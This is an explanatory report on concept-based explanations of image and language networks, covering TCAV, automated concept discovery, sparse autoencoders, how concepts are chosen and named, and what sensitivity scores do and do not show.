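# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: how concepts are chosen and what sensitivity scores show

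## What concept-based explanations are and what they are used to claim

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network does in terms of attributes that people recognise, such as colours, textures, objects or signs of disease, and score each attribute by how much it matters to the network's output. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and a user wants to know whether the stripes mattered. No part of the network is labelled "stripes", but the user can collect photographs of striped things, run them through the network, and compare the internal numbers they produce with the numbers that push the network towards "zebra". This comparison gives a score for "striped". Researchers disagree about what the user can infer from this score.

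They also use the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists four kinds: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that an algorithm finds in the network, prototypes (training samples or parts of them), and pieces of text that describe a class. "Striped" is an attribute that a person defines, and the zebra question is about how it relates to one of the network's classes. Other methods match concepts to single units inside the network, or highlight the parts of a picture that express a concept.

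### Layers, activations and directions

An image classifier is a sequence of layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a new list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous layer's list into another. The list a layer produces for one input is that layer's *activation*. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. The classifier labels a photograph "zebra" when the zebra logit is the highest.

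When one number in an activation increases slightly, the zebra logit changes at some rate. The *gradient* is the list of these rates, one for each number in the activation. An activation of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and an activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. The gradient is an arrow in this space that points in the direction in which the logit increases fastest.

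The other ingredient is a *linear classifier*. Training one on the activations of 30 striped photographs and 30 random ones means finding a flat plane that separates the striped points from the random points as well as possible.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) combines these parts in the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The *concept activation vector* (CAV) for "striped" is the arrow at right angles to the dividing plane, pointing to the striped side. The *conceptual sensitivity* for a photograph is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the photograph's activation moves along that arrow. The *TCAV score* is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive, so a score of 0.8 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 80 per cent of them.

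### Why score concepts instead of pixels

The usual alternative is a saliency map, which weights each pixel in a picture by its part in the classification. A saliency map of the zebra photograph might be bright along the animal's flank. This could mean that the stripes affected the classification, or that the black and white colouring or the outline of the belly did. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between which part of the image the model uses and what it has detected there.

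Kim and colleagues had two further complaints about saliency maps. Each map covers one picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general must look through many maps and form an impression. Users also cannot make a map test for a concept they choose, such as stripes. Kim and colleagues wanted a method that needs little expertise in machine learning, works for any concept a user can illustrate, leaves the network unchanged, and gives one number for a whole class.

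They also tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, worked out whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption, and showed saliency maps to 50 online workers. The workers identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Poeta and colleagues cite this work as showing that TCAV helps people find the important concepts better than standard methods do. However, the workers rated only saliency maps, so the experiment is evidence against two kinds of map but does not show how people would have read concept scores.

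TCAV is a *post-hoc* method, meaning that the user applies it to a finished network. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts* that the first part of a concept bottleneck model computes a value for each concept on a list and the second part predicts the class from those values, so a user can change the value for "striped" and see what happens to the prediction. Post-hoc methods are the only choice when an existing network can't be retrained, but Poeta and colleagues note that these methods don't guarantee that the network uses the concepts in the explanation.

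### Two meanings of "concept set"

Papers use "concept set" to mean two different things. Kim and colleagues, like Li, use it for the examples that represent one concept, such as a folder of striped photographs. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the list of concepts given to a method, and *CE-FAM* (2025) uses it for a list of animal attributes. The difference matters because badly chosen examples give a concept the wrong direction, while an inadequate list leaves concepts out.

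Li's zebra example uses three concepts (striped, zigzagged and dotted), with 50 images for each and ten batches of random images for contrast. In this report, the three concepts are the *concept set*, the 50 striped images are an *example set*, and the random images are the *reference examples*. The user computes the score on zebra photographs, which form the *probe dataset*. Rane and colleagues call this the auditing dataset. It is usually separate from the network's training data.

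### Five claims that a score may seem to support

A user who sees a high score for "striped" might conclude any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. *Decodability.* A simple classifier can read "striped" off the activations of some layer.
2. *Sensitivity.* The zebra logit rises when the activation moves along a direction named "striped".
3. *Reliance.* The zebra logit changes when the stripes themselves change in the photograph and everything else stays the same.
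4. *Coverage.* The concepts on the list, "striped" among them, account for most of the zebra logit.
5. *Importance in the world.* Stripes matter to what a zebra is, whatever the network does.

Each claim can be true while the next is false.

Researchers usually test decodability with a *probe*, a classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the technique in language research, Belinkov (2021) points out that the probe is trained separately from the network. The probe's accuracy therefore describes the activations and doesn't show whether the network uses the property for its task. For example, a network trained only on zebras and tigers could tell them apart by colour, and stripes would not help because both animals have them. A probe might still find stripes in the network's activations. Belinkov reports a similar experiment on language.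 He and two co-authors gave a linguistic property the same value in every training example, which made it useless for the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. Probes can also recover a good deal from the activations of networks with random settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing and unused by later computation. If later computation doesn't use the stripe information, the arrow for "striped" is at right angles to the gradient, and the sensitivity is zero.

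*Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a failed probe poor evidence that the information is absent, since another kind of probe might have found it. A network could thus rely on stripes that a linear classifier cannot detect. So although the five claims rank by how much they assert, a higher claim does not always imply the lower ones.

Conceptual sensitivity measures how a small step along an arrow affects the logit, and the arrow is named after the photographs that the user picked. Many readers go further and treat it as evidence that the network uses the concept. Schnoor and colleagues hold that the linear classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes a concept, and that sensitivity shows whether the network uses it. In the zebra example, "striped" and "zigzagged" pass a statistical test and "dotted" does not, and Li likewise concludes that the first two are useful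 to the network for identifying zebras. But if most of the striped photographs show animals on dry grass, the arrow points partly towards dry grass, and the zebra logit may rise for that reason. Removing the stripes from the animal while keeping the grass might then not change the logit.

Rane and colleagues tested a similar case with a skin-cancer classifier. They trained it on images without an overlay that imitates a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned the overlay as a shortcut. They then computed explanations on probe datasets in which the overlay appeared increasingly often in pictures of melanoma, raising its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.94. Two scores built on CAVs stayed high and fluctuated, while the score from the team's own method stayed below 1 per cent. However, the team was promoting a rival to TCAV, and it inferred from the training data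 that the correct score was zero. Adding and removing the overlay and measuring the change in output would have been a direct check, since a network can respond to an object it has never seen.

One test of reliance, the Causal Concept Effect, compares the network's output on versions of an input with and without the concept. Testing whether a network relies on stripes to recognise a zebra would require a picture of the same animal, in the same pose and light, without stripes. Poeta and colleagues describe how a second network can generate such missing versions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) takes a similar approach, combining the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant in one picture. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent.

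Such pictures also give the clearest measured case of information that can be decoded from a network even though the network relies on it little. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that ResNet-50 chose the label matching the texture for 48.4 per cent of a set of these pictures and the label matching the shape for 11.7 per cent. Yet they could extract more shape information from the later layers of such networks than the classifications reflected. The broader conclusion that these networks rely on texture has held up less well. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of setting one against another, and found that the networks rely mostly on local shape features. Findings about reliance therefore depend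 on how the experimenter alters the picture, and it is hard to keep everything else the same. Papers call an explanation *faithful* when it agrees with what the model computes, but they measure this agreement in different ways, of which altering the input is only one.

Removing the stripes may lower the zebra logit even if most of the logit comes from the mane, the outline of the body and the grass. A concept set of striped, zigzagged and dotted omits those other features, and the three TCAV scores don't reveal the omission, because the user computes each one separately. To measure coverage, or how much the concepts account for, researchers may fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model trained to reproduce the network's output from concept scores alone. Rane and colleagues instead calculate how much of the variation in a layer the concepts explain. For a network that estimates people's age from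 brain scans, 30 concepts together with the person's true age left about 22 per cent of the variation in the prediction unexplained. For the skin-cancer classifier, nine artefacts and nine diagnoses left about 55 per cent of the variation in the logits unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation in each case may come from listed concepts that the network encodes in a form a linear method misses. Good coverage can also mislead. If stripes and dry grass always occur together, a surrogate could reproduce the zebra logit from grass alone, even if the network relies on stripes.

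Suppose, finally, that the list includes dry grass, that the network does rely on it, and that the list accounts for nearly the whole logit. The explanation would still describe the network rather than zebras, since a zebra in a zoo without dry grass is still a zebra. Kim and colleagues found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image classifier. That finding describes the network, and probably the photographs it learned from, but hardly describes aprons. Rane and colleagues give a similar caution about their medical results: a high score means that the network's activations track a variable, not that the variable causes the outcome. One of their networks distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60.0 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, and their method attributed its final layer mainly to sex. When they retrained the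 network on data in which sex and drinking no longer went together, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. The original classifier had relied heavily on sex, and its scores were very little evidence of what drinking does to the brain.

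## How concepts are chosen and named

Rane and colleagues included sex in their list of concepts, so they could detect that the drinking classifier relied on it. If they had left it out, no score would have shown this. Researchers choose concepts in four ways. They collect examples of concepts they already have in mind, borrow concepts from a labelled dataset, use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the network's activations, or take a vocabulary from a language model or an ontology (an organised catalogue of concepts). Each concept also needs a name, which can be wrong even if the score is calculated correctly.

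### Examples that the user collects

With TCAV, the user makes almost every choice: the concept, the pictures that show it, the reference examples and the layer. The pictures don't have to resemble the network's training data. For "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest using pictures of hairstyles and of textures.

The example set can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine pictures of each candidate concept to test which concepts mattered to the class "dumbbell" in a standard image classifier. "Arms" came out as the most important, which agreed with an earlier visualisation where a picture generated for "dumbbell" included an arm holding the weight. But this result covers only one class, and Kim and colleagues claim only that small sets were sufficient in some cases. The search engine's ranking also shaped the concept, since pictures of flexed arms in gyms would probably give a different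 CAV from pictures of arms at rest.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that users can test only the concepts they think of. The possible concepts are unlimited, and a user who suspects that stripes matter may never think to test grass. But collecting examples suits a user with a specific worry. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier responds to gender can test that with labelled pictures of men and women.

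### Labels from an existing dataset

Existing datasets often contain suitable labelled pictures. Kim and colleagues took many of their concepts from a collection of labelled faces, from ImageNet (the dataset used to train most standard image classifiers), and from Broden, in which Bau and colleagues had labelled textures, objects and other visual concepts. The makers of the dataset choose the vocabulary, and the annotators decide which pictures fit each label. The user only selects concepts from that vocabulary and picks the reference examples and the layer. This makes it harder to skew the example sets towards a favoured result, and other researchers can repeat the analysis with the same pictures.

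However, the available labels limit what the user can find. Bau and colleagues built Broden for network dissection, a method that names single units in a network. They find the parts of pictures where a unit is most active and give the unit the label whose regions match best. They found a unit for "airplane" this way in a network trained only to distinguish scenes such as airfields and hangars. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the best match on a fixed list may still be wrong, because the list may lack the right concept. He takes this "bad lot" argument from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who used it against scientists' habit of believing the best explanation they have thought of.

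Suppose a dataset has labels for "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" but none for "high contrast". A unit that responds to contrast will get the label of whichever pattern has the most contrast in that dataset. If that pattern is "striped", the user will report a stripe detector. If most of the high-contrast regions in the dataset are striped, the match will be strong, so the user won't get the warning that a weak match would give.

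### Concepts discovered in the network

In both methods, researchers start with a concept and look for it in the network. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) call this supervised analysis in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. In unsupervised analysis, an algorithm first looks for patterns in the activations, and people name them afterwards.

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), does this for one class at a time:

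1. *Segment.* The analyst picks 50 training photographs of zebras. An algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels cuts each photograph up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that small textures and whole objects both have a chance to appear.
2. *Cluster.* The analyst resizes each piece to fit the network's input, with grey padding, and records its activation at a chosen layer. A clustering algorithm sorts the pieces into 25 groups by the distance between their activations. The analyst keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each group and discards groups that are small or come from only a few photographs.
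3. *Score.* Each remaining group serves as an example set for TCAV.

The analyst doesn't have to think of "striped" in advance, but still chooses the photographs, the sizes of the pieces, the layer, the number of groups and the rules for discarding them. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and clustering algorithms before making their choices. One of the algorithms typically produced 30 to 70 groups. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, defaults to 10 groups and a different layer, and users can change both. The number of concepts found for a class therefore depends partly on the settings.

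ACE can still turn up concepts that a user would not have thought to test. In the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked.

The method works less well for concepts that are not patches of pixels, such as the symmetry of a face or the number of people in a scene. It can also split what looks like one concept into several. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network distinguishes the three or they should count as a single concept, "ocean".

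The groups come without names. Ghorbani and colleagues describe their labels, such as "lava" for a group of pieces from volcano photographs, as their "subjective interpretation". When they asked 30 people to describe groups in one word, 56 per cent on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both answers fit the pieces, but they imply different things about the network, since one that detects faces would not respond to a person with their back to the camera.

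#### Factorisation

*CRAFT* (2023) is a successor to ACE designed to fix several of its weaknesses. ACE puts each image piece in exactly one group, although a piece may show both stripes and grass, and the grey padding around each piece may affect the activations. CRAFT uses rectangular crops, which many networks were trained on, and can assign several concepts to each crop in different amounts. The user starts from photographs that the network labels "zebra", including those it mislabels, because the aim is to explain the network and not the human labels.

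The crops' activations form a table *A*, with one row for each crop. No entry is negative, because the layers that CRAFT analyses produce only zeros and positive numbers. The user chooses how many concepts to look for, and an algorithm searches for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, such that

*A* ≈ *U* × *W*

Each row of *W* is a direction in activation space that represents one concept, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. This technique is called *non-negative matrix factorisation*.

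A small invented example has three crops, two concepts and a layer with three numbers. One solution uses the directions P = (2, 0, 1) and Q = (0, 1, 1). Another uses R = (4, 1, 3) and S = (2, 2, 3).

| Crop | Activation | In terms of P and Q | In terms of R and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 3) | 2P + 1Q | 1R + 0S |
| 2 | (2, 2, 3) | 1P + 2Q | 0R + 1S |
| 3 | (6, 3, 6) | 3P + 3Q | 1R + 1S |

Both solutions reproduce every activation exactly. In the first, every crop mixes the two concepts, while in the second, crop 1 contains only R and crop 2 contains only S. Someone who names a concept by looking at the crops that contain it would look at different crops in each case and might well choose different names.

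More varied data can remove the ambiguity. If there were also a crop of pure P, the second solution would fail, because P equals two thirds of R minus one third of S, and the method doesn't allow negative amounts. But the user may not find such crops, and *CRAFT* acknowledges that the factorisation is generally not unique.

The user also decides when a concept is too mixed to understand. CRAFT can then split it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. To score concepts, CRAFT varies their amounts at random and measures how much the network's output changes. Unlike the TCAV score, this score doesn't depend on gradients. A person still has to name the concepts.

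#### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models mostly discover features first and name them afterwards. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this approach as unsupervised feature learning. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation by multiplying each nonzero number by a fixed direction for that position in the list and adding the results. Each position, with its direction, is a *feature*. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "legal language".

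The researcher chooses the layer, the training texts, the length of the list and how sparse it should be, but the resulting features also depend on the random values from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and changed only these starting values. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. An older kind of autoencoder was more stable than the current standard. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

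Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial dataset with known features, the autoencoders sometimes learned the correct plane in activation space but different directions within it on each run. In the example above, P and Q likewise lie in the same plane as R and S. An unstable feature may therefore reflect something real, but its name may not fit any feature in the next run.

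In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on an artificial dataset with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values. The random versions scored similarly to the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on reading properties off the features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

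A convincing description is weak evidence that training has found a feature of the model, since nearly random features get convincing descriptions too. Reappearance across runs is better evidence, and a user can check for it by training a few autoencoders and keeping the features they share. Good overall performance can't replace this check, because functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Even a feature that reappears can have the wrong name, and autoencoders of the same design may share a bias.

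#### When several lists fit equally well

In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) let an expert choose among several possible sets of concepts. Their program generates many candidate combinations, discards the inaccurate ones and picks a varied selection to show the expert. They tested it on a dataset they made, with six clusters of points arranged in a hexagon. Fifteen yes-or-no concepts could divide the clusters, and seven combinations of these concepts were each enough to classify the points correctly. The best selection methods found six of the seven combinations, and the worst found one. In data from hospital records, the program found four of the five concepts the researchers had defined, but missed blood pressure.

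Accuracy did not distinguish the seven combinations, so the expert chose the one they preferred. This is reasonable for Brown and colleagues, who were building a new model that would use whichever concepts the expert picked. It is riskier when explaining a finished network, because an expert who picks the most familiar of several equally good lists may mistake concepts that could describe the network for the ones it uses.

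### Vocabularies from an ontology or a language model

The last approach starts with names and finds directions for them. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, take the names from the category pages of the English Wikipedia, which form a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones. Their method inserts into the language model a layer that expresses each activation as a list of similarities to the chosen concepts, then retrains the later layers to work with the result. Users can weaken a concept such as "politics" and see how the output changes.

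The search for concepts works as follows. The user supplies a collection of texts and sets the number of concepts. The program runs the name or definition of each candidate category through the early layers of the model, and the resulting activation gives the concept's direction. It then measures how much the texts differ in that direction. For a concept *c*, this is the variance

V(*c*) = Var( **c** · **a**(*t*) ) over all texts *t*,

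where **c** is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and **a**(*t*) is the activation for a text. If "sport" had a variance of 0.02 and its subcategory "football" had 0.05, moving from the broad category to the narrow one would gain 0.03. The search starts at the top of the hierarchy and first explores categories whose subcategories bring large gains on average. In the experiments it stopped at 100 concepts.

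The concepts are categories chosen by Wikipedia's editors, and their directions come from the model. A category is included if it varies enough across the user's texts. Nobody has to interpret a cluster. But high variance shows only that the texts differ along a direction, and the output may not depend on it. The name may also fit the direction badly. The activation for the word "politics" could reflect other things the model represents about the input, such as the fact that it is a single word.

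The altered model classified news articles about as well as the original (91.9 per cent correct, compared with 91.6), so the 100 directions keep enough information for the task, at least after retraining. But 100 other directions might do as well, so this result doesn't show that the names are right.

Bidusa and Markovitch chose an ontology partly because they distrusted lists of concepts from domain experts or language models. A language model is a black box, so using one to explain another brings back the problem of trust. A language model asked for the visible features of zebras will also probably list what people write about them, such as stripes, a mane, hooves and perhaps grassland. If the photographs in the training data carry an agency's watermark and the classifier relies on it, the list will probably omit the watermark, because the language model has not seen those photographs.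 Such a list is an easy way to get candidate concepts, but a user still needs to look at the data and the network.

Someone must also connect the words to the network. One option is to collect pictures for each word, but these have the same problems as other example sets. Another, which Lee and colleagues mention, is to define a concept by its text in a model that handles both words and images. The user then depends on how that model connects a word such as "striped" to pictures.

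An ontology or knowledge graph also includes relations between concepts, such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". Lee and colleagues borrow the term *ontological commitment* for a vocabulary's choice of concepts and relations. Grouping cats and dogs as "pets", for example, makes it easy to predict that they appear with people, which a zoological grouping doesn't. A network may group classes differently from the vocabulary used to explain it. Lee and colleagues compare the animal hierarchy in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that follows zoology here, with the groups that emerge from the last layer of a small image classifier. The classifier's groups follow the similarity of the animals' typical backgrounds. An explanation that uses WordNet's groups may therefore combine classes that the network separates.

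### One example set, three names

Räz has a general argument about names that applies to most of these methods. He distinguishes a concept's extension, meaning all the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it. It follows from something's being a cat, for instance, that it is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. His argument runs:

1. Methods such as network dissection and TCAV require people to specify or recognise a concept through instances of it.
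2. The instances are only a part of the concept's extension.
3. Different concepts can share that part.
4. So the instances do not settle which concept the network has.

Räz doubts whether people can tell which concepts a network has. A picture region that people would call a plane could equally be a shiny tube with horizontal bars. His *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses the description "a tube with wings". Räz relates this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis that what a word refers to is indeterminate. He does not deny that networks have concepts, which he thinks requires neither consciousness nor mental states. He also thinks the evidence shows that networks learn relations between concepts, such as the one between planes and hangars.

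The same problem arises with stripes. Suppose a user collects 30 photographs of shirts, awnings and upholstery. All of them are striped. All of them also have high contrast, and all show a fine repeated texture. The user runs them through the network along with 30 random photographs. The linear classifier receives 60 activations **a**₁ to **a**₆₀ and, for each one, a label *y* that is 1 for the example set and 0 for the random photographs. Training finds the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

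Σ loss( **w** · **a**ᵢ + *b*, *y*ᵢ ),

and the CAV is **w** divided by its length.

This calculation does not use the concept's name. Whether the user calls the folder "striped", "high contrast" or "fine repeated texture", the CAV, the conceptual sensitivity for every zebra photograph and the TCAV score are the same. Kim and colleagues' statistical test cannot show which name is right, because it repeats the training against many batches of random images and checks that the scores are consistent, and the result does not depend on the name.

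One might reply that examples never settle a meaning completely, and that people still learn words from a few of them. But people manage this partly because they find the same things similar, and a network may group pictures in a way that no person would. The choice of name also has practical consequences, because each name leads to different predictions about new pictures:

| New picture | Striped | High contrast | Fine repeated texture |
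|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper with broad, faint stripes | yes | no | no |
| One black disc on white paper | no | yes | no |
| Pale gravel | no | no | yes |

A user who takes the score to mean that stripes matter would expect the wallpaper to push the network towards "zebra" and the gravel not to. Pictures like these can be used to test whether a concept's name fits.

### Contrast sets

The most direct remedy is to change the reference examples. Kim and colleagues do this with *relative CAVs*, where the user contrasts one concept with related ones instead of random images. For "striped", the reference examples might be dotted and meshed textures. These also have repeated patterns, so the classifier can't separate the two sets by repetition alone.

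An invented example shows how much this can change. A layer produces two numbers. The first rises with contrast and the second with the amount of parallel edges. To keep the arithmetic simple, the CAV runs from the average of the reference examples to the average of the striped ones.

- The striped photographs average (5, 3) and the random ones (1, 2). The arrow is (4, 1), which points mostly towards contrast.
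- Dotted photographs with the same contrast as the striped ones average (5, 1). Against these, the arrow is (0, 2), which points only towards parallel edges.

Now suppose the zebra logit depends only on contrast, rising by one for each unit of the first number. With the same pictures in the "striped" folder, the conceptual sensitivity is 0.97 when the reference examples are random and zero when they are dotted. In the random case, the user concludes that stripes matter.

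A contrast set can rule out any name that fits both the concept pictures and the contrast pictures equally well. If "striped" keeps its high score against dotted pictures with the same light-dark contrast, that contrast does not explain the score. But the contrast set rules out only the properties that the user thought to match. If the striped pictures show clothes and the dotted ones show wallpaper, the CAV may point towards clothes. The score also has a narrower meaning, since it now concerns the difference between stripes and dots.

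Räz suggests using artificial datasets to get more control. If a computer draws the pictures, the researcher can label the parts and textures as well as the classes, and can vary one at a time. He thinks the main difficulty is finding a principled way to label these intermediate concepts. The network may also process drawings differently from photographs.

### Sorting and visualising

A user can also check a CAV by using it to sort pictures that were not used to make it. Kim and colleagues rank the pictures by the angle between each picture's activation and the CAV, smallest first. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. When they sorted neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties.

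They present this as confirmation that CAVs reflect the intended concepts, and also as a way to find biases in the example set. The pinstripe result is better suited to finding bias. It suggests that the "CEO" direction is closely related to business clothes, and a network could have such a direction without distinguishing a chief executive from a lawyer. Since the images were all of stripes, they also provided little evidence for or against other names for the direction. Pictures of women executives in plain dresses and of men in suits at weddings would have been more informative.

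Sorting pictures along a direction is therefore a good way to show that its name is wrong. If gravel and black discs rank above faint stripes, "striped" is a poor name for the direction. If the striped pictures rank first, that supports the name, but only over the alternatives included in the set. Sorting also does not show whether the network's output depends on the direction.

Visualisation, unlike sorting, doesn't need a collection of images. Kim and colleagues start from a random image and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the activation along the concept activation vector (CAV). They report that the resulting patterns for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" resembled those concepts. This method can expose a fault in the example set that sorting might miss. For example, if grass appears in the image for "striped", the example photographs probably contained too much grass.

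But someone still has to interpret the resulting image. An image of bold black and white bars would fit all three names in the example. Räz adds that researchers have to constrain the process to get natural-looking images, and that these constraints can introduce artefacts. The process can also stop at an image that is better only than very similar images.

Because every check has weaknesses, Räz recommends using several. He takes the idea from population biology, which has the slogan "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". If TCAV and a visualisation method separately detect the same concept, their agreement supports both results. The support is weaker if the user visualises the CAV itself, because both results then come from the same photographs. It is weaker still if the same person names the concept in both.

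### Criteria for representation

The checks so far ask what a direction responds to. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what more it would take to say that part of a network *represents* a property. Her examples are language models, but her three criteria also apply to stripes:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
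- *Use.* The network uses this information to do its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

Harding draws these from the philosophy of cognitive science and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

The user tests for information with a probe. Let *Z* be the property, H(*Z*) the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activations, and *L* the probe's average error on new examples, measured in the same units. The activations then carry at least H(*Z*) − *L* of information about *Z*. If half the pictures are striped, the initial uncertainty is one bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.3 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about stripes. This test helps with the naming problem because it requires a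 label for *Z* on every picture in a varied collection. In the original 30 photographs, the labels for "striped", "high contrast" and "fine repeated texture" are all the same. Adding wallpaper, discs and gravel makes the labels differ, so the user can train a separate probe for each property. All three probes may well succeed, because a layer can carry information about many properties at once.

Testing whether a network uses information about a property requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activation so that it carries less of that information, leaves everything else in it as it was, and checks whether the network does its task worse. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding therefore proposes to reduce it for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble those layers. She suggests, for instance, considering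 only linear probes, or only the smallest successful probe. Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult, because changing one property may disturb another. Harding gives the example of a language model that must complete "The man with the children" with "waves" or "wave". Its activation may carry both whether each noun is singular or plural and the grammatical structure of the sentence, and an edit to one could damage the other.

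If the experimenter could meet both demands, the use test would separate the three names better than any other check. Removing information about stripes would make the network worse at recognizing zebras, while removing information about contrast would not, or the reverse. The test would still not measure reliance, because the picture stays the same.

Misrepresentation matters because people want explanations of a network's errors as well as its successes. In one of Harding's examples, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model can represent a word's part of speech incorrectly. *Representation in large language models* agrees with Harding about information and largely about use, but rejects misrepresentation as a criterion.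 It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation alone explains success or failure, so a test for representation should not include the possibility of error.

With images, whether the network has misrepresented something also depends on how the concept is named. Suppose a white horse stands behind a fence, the bars cast shadows across its body, and the network classifies it as a zebra. If the direction represents "striped coat", the network has misrepresented the horse. If it represents "parallel dark bars", the network has represented the picture correctly, and the mistake is in the later step from bars to zebras. Both names are consistent with the wrong answer, so the user needs more pictures to choose between them, such as zebras whose stripes are faint or partly hidden by mud.

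## What the sensitivity score measures

Since the name of a concept plays no part in the calculation, the meaning of the score depends on the arithmetic and on the pictures. Kim and colleagues divide the network at the chosen layer. The layers up to that point turn an input *x* into an activation **a**(*x*), and the remaining layers turn the activation into the zebra logit, *h*(**a**). The calculation then has three steps:

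1. *Find the direction.* The user trains the linear classifier and scales its weights **w** to length one, which gives the CAV, **v** = **w** / |**w**|.
2. *Measure the sensitivity.* For each zebra photograph, the conceptual sensitivity is the change in the logit for a tiny step along the CAV, divided by the length of the step:

   S(*x*) = lim [ *h*(**a**(*x*) + ε**v**) − *h*(**a**(*x*)) ] / ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇*h*(**a**(*x*)) · **v**.

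Here ∇*h* is the gradient. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of the two lists and adding the products.
3. *Count.* The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with S(*x*) > 0.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so each activation has two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the probe dataset has five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity |
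|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| 4 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| 5 | (−10, 0) | −6.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The average sensitivity is −0.4, so the same small step in all five photographs would lower the zebra logit on average.

A sensitivity is a change in the logit per unit of distance in the layer, and a unit of distance means something different in each layer and network. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain that the score counts signs to avoid depending on this unknown scale. Kim and colleagues mention that a user could work with the sizes of the sensitivities instead.

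### Relative CAVs

The same steps apply to relative CAVs, which contrast a concept with related concepts instead of random images. Kim and colleagues suggest relative CAVs for concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs are far from perpendicular. Many of their results, including those for stripes and zebras, use relative CAVs.

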